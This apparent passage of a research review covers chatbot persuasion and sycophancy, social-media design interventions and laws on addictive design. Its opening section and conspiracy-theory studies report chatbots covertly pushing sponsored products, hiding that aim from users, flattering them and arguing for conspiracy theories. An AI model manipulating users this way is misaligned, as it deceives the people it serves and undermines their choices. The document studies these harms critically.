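Advertising gives a company a clearer reason to hide a chatbot's purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing without influence should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

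| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

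A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade participants, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but switching the chatbot from neutral descriptions to active persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models had similar effects. Telling the chatbot to hide its intention made it less persuasive, but it was still much more effective than placing the sponsored books first.

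The case for calling this hidden influence is much stronger than in the other experiments, because the chatbot had an undisclosed purpose that most participants failed to notice. But the choice of book was a matter of taste, and the sponsored books were picked at random, so the chatbots changed people's choices without necessarily making them worse. Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups.

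The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book after being persuaded no longer wanted it once they knew. The rest kept their choice. It is hard to say that they were wronged if autonomy depends on endorsing one's own choices, but they were wronged if it depends on freedom from hidden influence, because they had chosen without knowing what the chatbot was doing.

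Disclosing the promotion with a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share of people choosing a promoted book by only 5.7 percentage points. This was not statistically significant, although the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 12 points. Perhaps people saw the labels and didn't mind, as they might accept a bookseller's recommendation. But a label shows only that someone has paid for the promotion, not how the chatbot chose its arguments or what it might have written about a different book, so users can still find it hard to allow for the chatbot's influence.

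The experiments show what a chatbot can do when a company instructs it to sell particular products. They don't establish that companies give such instructions, or that someone who lets a chatbot choose a novel would be as easy to steer when choosing a mortgage.

### When chatbots pull people away from their first view

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence that sycophancy may not matter much for everyday decisions. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

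The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices away from that leaning, bringing the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. People who used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

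If a reply has 63% more arguments on one side, about 38% of its arguments are still on the other. People may already have thought of the reasons for their own view, in which case the objections would teach them more. The chatbots in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, report one fact at a time and, in sycophantic rounds, choose it to please the user. More sycophancy did weaken the benefit in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but even the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic didn't push people significantly further towards their initial leaning than deciding alone did.

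The results also complicate the claim that companies will profit from ever more agreement. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred agreeable chatbots, but they were comparing them with chatbots that challenged them. Both results could be right if people like some agreement but find too much tiresome. In that case, tuning chatbots for approval would tend to keep them about as sycophantic as they are now.

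Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is broad, but the researchers chose the decisions that people discussed, and people had little reason to be attached to a leaning they had formed a minute earlier. Someone who returns to a chatbot every night to discuss a grievance chooses the subject, supplies most of the facts and may get annoyed at objections. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would hold in those conversations.

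Research on conspiracy theories comes closer, because it deals with beliefs people already hold. In "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In a follow-up, "Just the Facts", the effect disappeared when the chatbot could not use factual counter-evidence, which suggests people were responding to reasons and not just to a confident tone.

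The chatbot in these experiments had instructions to disagree, so the results show that a chatbot can correct a false belief, but not that one tuned to please users would do so. In "Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies" (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and participants rated the chatbot more favourably when it promoted the theory. Requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

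The four-week experiment on news headlines suggested that correcting one belief doesn't necessarily prepare people to check the next. The conspiracy experiments measured what people believed two months later, but did not measure whether they had started looking for counter-evidence themselves.

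## Design changes and laws meant to protect attention and judgement

Companies, researchers and lawmakers have tried to limit these harms by changing app interfaces, the formulas that rank clips, the way chatbots answer, or the rules companies must follow. Most trials of these remedies measured how much people used a product, so they can show that someone spent half an hour less on it, but not that the person concentrates or reasons any better.

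### Interrupting the scroll

Interruptions might help people stop scrolling sooner. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds on 104 people in the United States and Britain over a week. Whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts, an app on their phone triggered one of the three at random. The first was a pop-up suggesting a break, much like the reminders TikTok and Instagram already use. The second covered the screen with black spots and the third made the phone vibrate, both building to full strength over three and a half minutes.

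People stopped soonest after the pop-up, with a median of 7 seconds, compared with 28 for the vibration and 56 for the spots. The spots took longest partly because 90% of them appeared in the last 30 seconds, so there was little to notice at first. The pop-up also suited impulsive people best, while the choice of interruption mattered little to people who were not impulsive. But people rated the pop-up less favourably if they ignored it for more than about 15 seconds, whereas ratings of the spots stayed about the same.

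The study had no group that scrolled without interruptions, so we can't tell how many people would have stopped anyway. Participants also had a small incentive to stop, because they earned 50p for each completed questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared only when they stopped after an interruption. In about 14% of cases they were scrolling again within five minutes. The true figure is probably higher, because the app didn't record sessions shorter than 15 minutes.

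*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people their own faces while they watched short videos. In a Korean laboratory, 84 people watched YouTube Shorts for up to half an hour, with a five-second interruption after every 20 videos. During the interruptions, one group saw live video of their own face, while the other groups saw a selfie taken earlier, their name, or a black screen. The group that saw their name watched an average of 94 videos, compared with 61 for the live video, 57 for the black screen and 54 for the selfie.

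The researchers had intended the black screen as a control, but people were more willing to keep using it than any of the other interruptions. In interviews, most of those who had seen it said they had noticed their own faint reflection. That might explain their willingness, although the four groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about self-awareness. The experiment also can't show that any of the interruptions reduced viewing, because every group had them.

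Many people want to change what they watch as well as how long they watch. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, surveyed 606 American YouTube users. Of the changes these users wanted to make, 37% were about spending less time and 51% were about watching more or less of some kind of video. The researchers then built an app with two modes. Explore opened on a page of popular videos, played the next one automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened on a search box and had no autoplay or related videos. For a week each, 46 people used Explore, Focus and a version that let them switch between the two:

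| Median | Explore | Focus | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

People spent about a quarter more time in Focus mode than in Explore mode, yet felt more in control in Focus. They started fewer videos there and stayed longer with each one. A company or regulator that judged the modes only by minutes spent would wrongly favour Explore for these users, who had all said they wanted more control over their viewing. However, Explore was deliberately made more distracting than necessary, and neither mode had personalised recommendations. The version that let people switch between modes also always came last, when they knew the app best.

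The Wellspent app lets people set their own limits on social media use. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to try Wellspent or carry on as usual. Those with Wellspent chose the social media app they found most troublesome, usually Instagram, and set how long they could use it before a full-screen reminder appeared. They could then leave the app or dismiss the reminder. Over three weeks, their daily time on that app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the control group.

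Only 45 people supplied screen-time figures for this comparison. The Wellspent group also started higher, at 77 minutes a day compared with 59 for the control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Scores on the trial's main outcome, a questionnaire about problematic social media use, did not improve significantly. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the app.

In about a third of cases, people stopped using the app within a minute of getting a reminder. The group received 19,522 reminders in one week, or roughly 80 per person per day, and some people complained that reminders came back after being dismissed. People who get that many reminders may spend less time on Instagram without being interrupted any less during the day.

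None of these four studies tested attention or reasoning. Sustained attention improved in the trial that blocked mobile internet, but that trial removed far more than a feed. To find out whether a pop-up has a similar benefit, researchers would have to test users' attention before and after several weeks of use and compare the results with those of a group that has no pop-up.

### Ranking by what people ask for

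Bonsai, the tool 15 people used to write their own feeds, replaces the feed's ranking instead of interrupting the user. It works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes what they want in ordinary words, such as "careful posts about climate policy, no party politics". A language model suggests accounts and searches to draw on, and turns the description into a list of things to include or limit, which the user can edit. The model then scores each new post from 0 to 10 against this list, and the software drops any that score zero. It orders the rest by relevance, newness and popularity, weighted as the user chooses.

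The software doesn't use a user's own clicks or viewing time to guess what they want. But if they choose the "Trending" setting, other people's engagement still affects the ranking, because popularity depends on likes, reposts and replies.

El Malki and colleagues asked seven raters to judge 420 posts from 14 of these feeds. The raters considered 70% of the posts relevant and said the user's instructions should have kept out 7%. That error rate may be tolerable for someone who dislikes football but not for someone trying to avoid gambling. All but one of the study's 15 participants were academics, who may find it easier than most people to put their wishes into writing.

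The study didn't measure how much engagement a platform would lose. Meta's chronological feeds, which also ignored predicted engagement, reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth. A feed that matches people's stated interests might keep them on the platform longer than a chronological one, or they might find what they want and leave. Having a language model read every post is also slow and expensive, which El Malki and colleagues mention as one reason large platforms have not widely adopted such rankings.

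Surveys require less of users, because a platform can question a few people and add predictions of everyone else's answers to its ranking formula. The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers. With that correlation, and assuming answers follow a bell curve, showing only the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would raise the average real answer by about 0.35 standard deviations. Perfect predictions would raise it by about 1.75.

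A company can limit the loss of engagement by giving the survey predictions a small weight, but then the feed hardly changes. Some of the loss may also be temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. El Malki and colleagues also describe an experiment in which ranking anti-democratic posts lower reduced hostility between political parties without making the feed worse to use. So platforms can sometimes pursue another goal without giving up much, though none of this evidence concerns attention.

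### A bedtime reminder that increased night-time use

A platform can also use its feed to encourage people to stop watching. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

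The software ranked these reminder clips like any others, except that between 1 and 5 a.m. it added a small bonus to their scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user receives in a day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the bonus group with 100,000 from the other 90%.

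During the campaign, the bonus group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 am, and 2.18% more over the whole day. After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. The campaign almost certainly caused the increase, because the two groups had behaved almost identically beforehand and people who never opened the app at night showed no change.

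Only 18.5% of the bonus group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus must have been much larger than 14.75%. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by 93%. This is probably too high, because it compares the increase with the average night use of all users, including the third who never opened the app at night, while everyone who got a reminder through the bonus was already watching at night.

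Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender data it would not otherwise have collected. A recommender can discover that a viewer likes a certain kind of clip only by showing it to them. Suppose it predicts a value of 0.20 for a viewer's response to celebrity clips, and the feed includes only clips with a predicted value of at least 0.25. The recommender never shows the viewer a celebrity clip, so its estimate never changes, even if the viewer would love them.

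The bonus then lifts one reminder into the feed, and the viewer watches to the end. The software records this as 1, but doesn't record that the clip was about going to bed. The estimate rises to 0.20 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.28 under the simple learning rule that describes how people adjust to rewards, with a learning rate of 0.1. Celebrity clips now reach the feed without any bonus, as do other things that celebrity fans tend to watch.

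Changes in the feeds fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% higher in the bonus group than in the control group. The share for anime was 2.5% higher, and the share for books was 2.4% lower. Categories popular with celebrity fans generally gained the most. People did not spend more time on live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose.

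The researchers couldn't observe how the recommender worked, however, and one result doesn't fit their explanation well. The share for celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share for games. Perhaps the reminders caught people's interest and kept them up, and some got used to staying up later. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of videos. But if feeds contain more games and fewer books at 3 am, staying up later would also change the mix.

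The platform could test whether reminders increase use through the recommender's training by showing two groups the same reminders and leaving one group's responses out of the training data. If use rose only in the group whose responses were included, the training would be responsible, and a pop-up outside the feed should be safer than a reminder inside it, because the recommender wouldn't treat attention to the pop-up as interest in a kind of video.

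The experiment did not measure sleep, attention or whether people were glad to have stayed up. Some may have enjoyed a better selection of clips. But the company said it wanted to reduce late-night use, and its campaign increased it for at least two months. The campaign could have looked successful in a test that counted only how many people watched a reminder to the end.

### Making chatbot users stop and think

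Designers can make a chatbot require users to examine an answer before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

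The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and significantly fewer than the what-if group. But it did not do significantly better than the control group, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add such a prompt. People thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, so a company that went by users' ratings might choose the less effective one.

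A second analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks, and appears to reverse the result. In it, the odds of a correct judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. However, in the same analysis people did better on the tasks with planted errors, although their raw scores on those tasks were worse. This may be because the analysis counted mistakes as correct answers. If so, the prompt reduced mistakes, even compared with no prompt. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

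The prompts also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o had written specific assumptions for people to choose from at each step, which may have drawn their attention to the fault, while the what-if questions came from a template. Because participants had the AI's plan and draft throughout, the experiment tested how well they checked its work, not whether they could plan the task themselves.

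Some chatbots have a mode that holds back the answer and guides students with questions and hints. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT, called study mode, in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. In the Turkish school trial, a tutor that gave hints avoided the loss in exam marks that a plain chatbot caused. But a student at home who finds study mode annoying can turn it off. OpenAI did not publish a trial of students' unaided performance when it launched study mode.

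In August 2025 OpenAI also introduced reminders that suggest a break during long ChatGPT sessions. These might help someone who has spent the evening in a roleplay, but they would do nothing for the buyer of the train card, who asked one question and left. The reminders might not even reduce use. If a company tested several and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day, that reminder would itself be engagement optimisation.

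### What the laws and court cases target

Most of the legal action concerns children and teenagers, and each measure targets particular features:

| Law or case | Feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Design that hooks young users | Trial judge let it stand in June 2026; both companies appealed in July |
| EU case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, personalised ranking | Law in force; preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |
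| EU Digital Fairness Act | Addictive and manipulative design in consumer services | Planned, not yet law |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications for under-18s | Passed in 2024; takes effect 180 days after the state issues final rules |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds and notifications for under-18s | Passed in 2024; appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 |
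| New York's law on AI companions | Chatbots that users may mistake for people | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots, with extra rules for children | In force since January 2026 |

The Los Angeles case concerned a young woman who said she became addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). It also held YouTube liable. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

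The $6 million verdict reported in Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* is small for Meta, which earns that much in about 13 minutes, so the case matters more as a guide to similar lawsuits. American law largely protects platforms from claims about what their users post, so the plaintiff challenged their design instead. But the jury considered harm to one person's mental health, so its verdict doesn't establish that the platforms weaken attention, or how many other users they have harmed.

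The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in 2024, and Meinhardt and colleagues quote its concern that the design "may stimulate behavioral addictions". In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking broke the law, and that users could too easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. TikTok rejected this view. It can respond or offer changes before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

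The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026. The act would cover addictive design and dark patterns in many more consumer services, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before it binds companies.

New York and California both bar platforms from giving under-18s a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Platforms can still show them a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Both states also restrict notifications at night. Virginia's legislature set a default limit of one hour a day on each social media app for under-16s, which parents can change. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block the law.

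The chatbot laws require much less. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires a similar reminder for users known to be children, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An early draft of California's law would have banned variable rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. Neither law bans sycophancy or engagement hooks in general.

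### Speech, paternalism and enforcement

In the United States, companies argue that choosing which posts to show is speech, so the government can't dictate how they rank a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It did not decide whether the argument also covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed ranked purely by predicted watch time would be close to that kind, but real feeds also take quality into account. Limits on autoplay or late-night notifications are easier to defend because they leave the platform free to choose what it shows.

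A second objection is that these laws treat people as unable to manage their own time. This objection is weaker for a ten-year-old than for an adult, and weaker against a default that people can change than against a ban. Many adults also want help. When Allcott and colleagues offered people optional time limits, most used them. But it is hard to write a law that limits only the time people regret. SwitchTube's users spent more time in the mode that gave them more control, and an hourly limit would apply equally to a yoga lesson and a series of quarrels.

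These rules are hard to enforce. To protect children, a platform has to identify them, which may mean checking everyone's age and collecting more personal data. A company can also comply with a rule but keep the effect the rule was meant to prevent. It could replace endless scrolling with a "Next" button, or show every teenager the clips that most people watch longest, without using personal data. A reminder every three hours would come too late to counter a farewell message that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half.

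Regulators could instead require companies to test each change on a random group of users and report the results. The bedtime campaign shows why these tests need to last for months and measure the intended outcome. If lawmakers want to protect attention or judgement, companies would also have to measure those abilities, for instance by asking volunteers from each group to take a sustained attention test or look for planted mistakes in a chatbot's answers. Outside researchers would need access to the data, because companies have a financial interest in the results.
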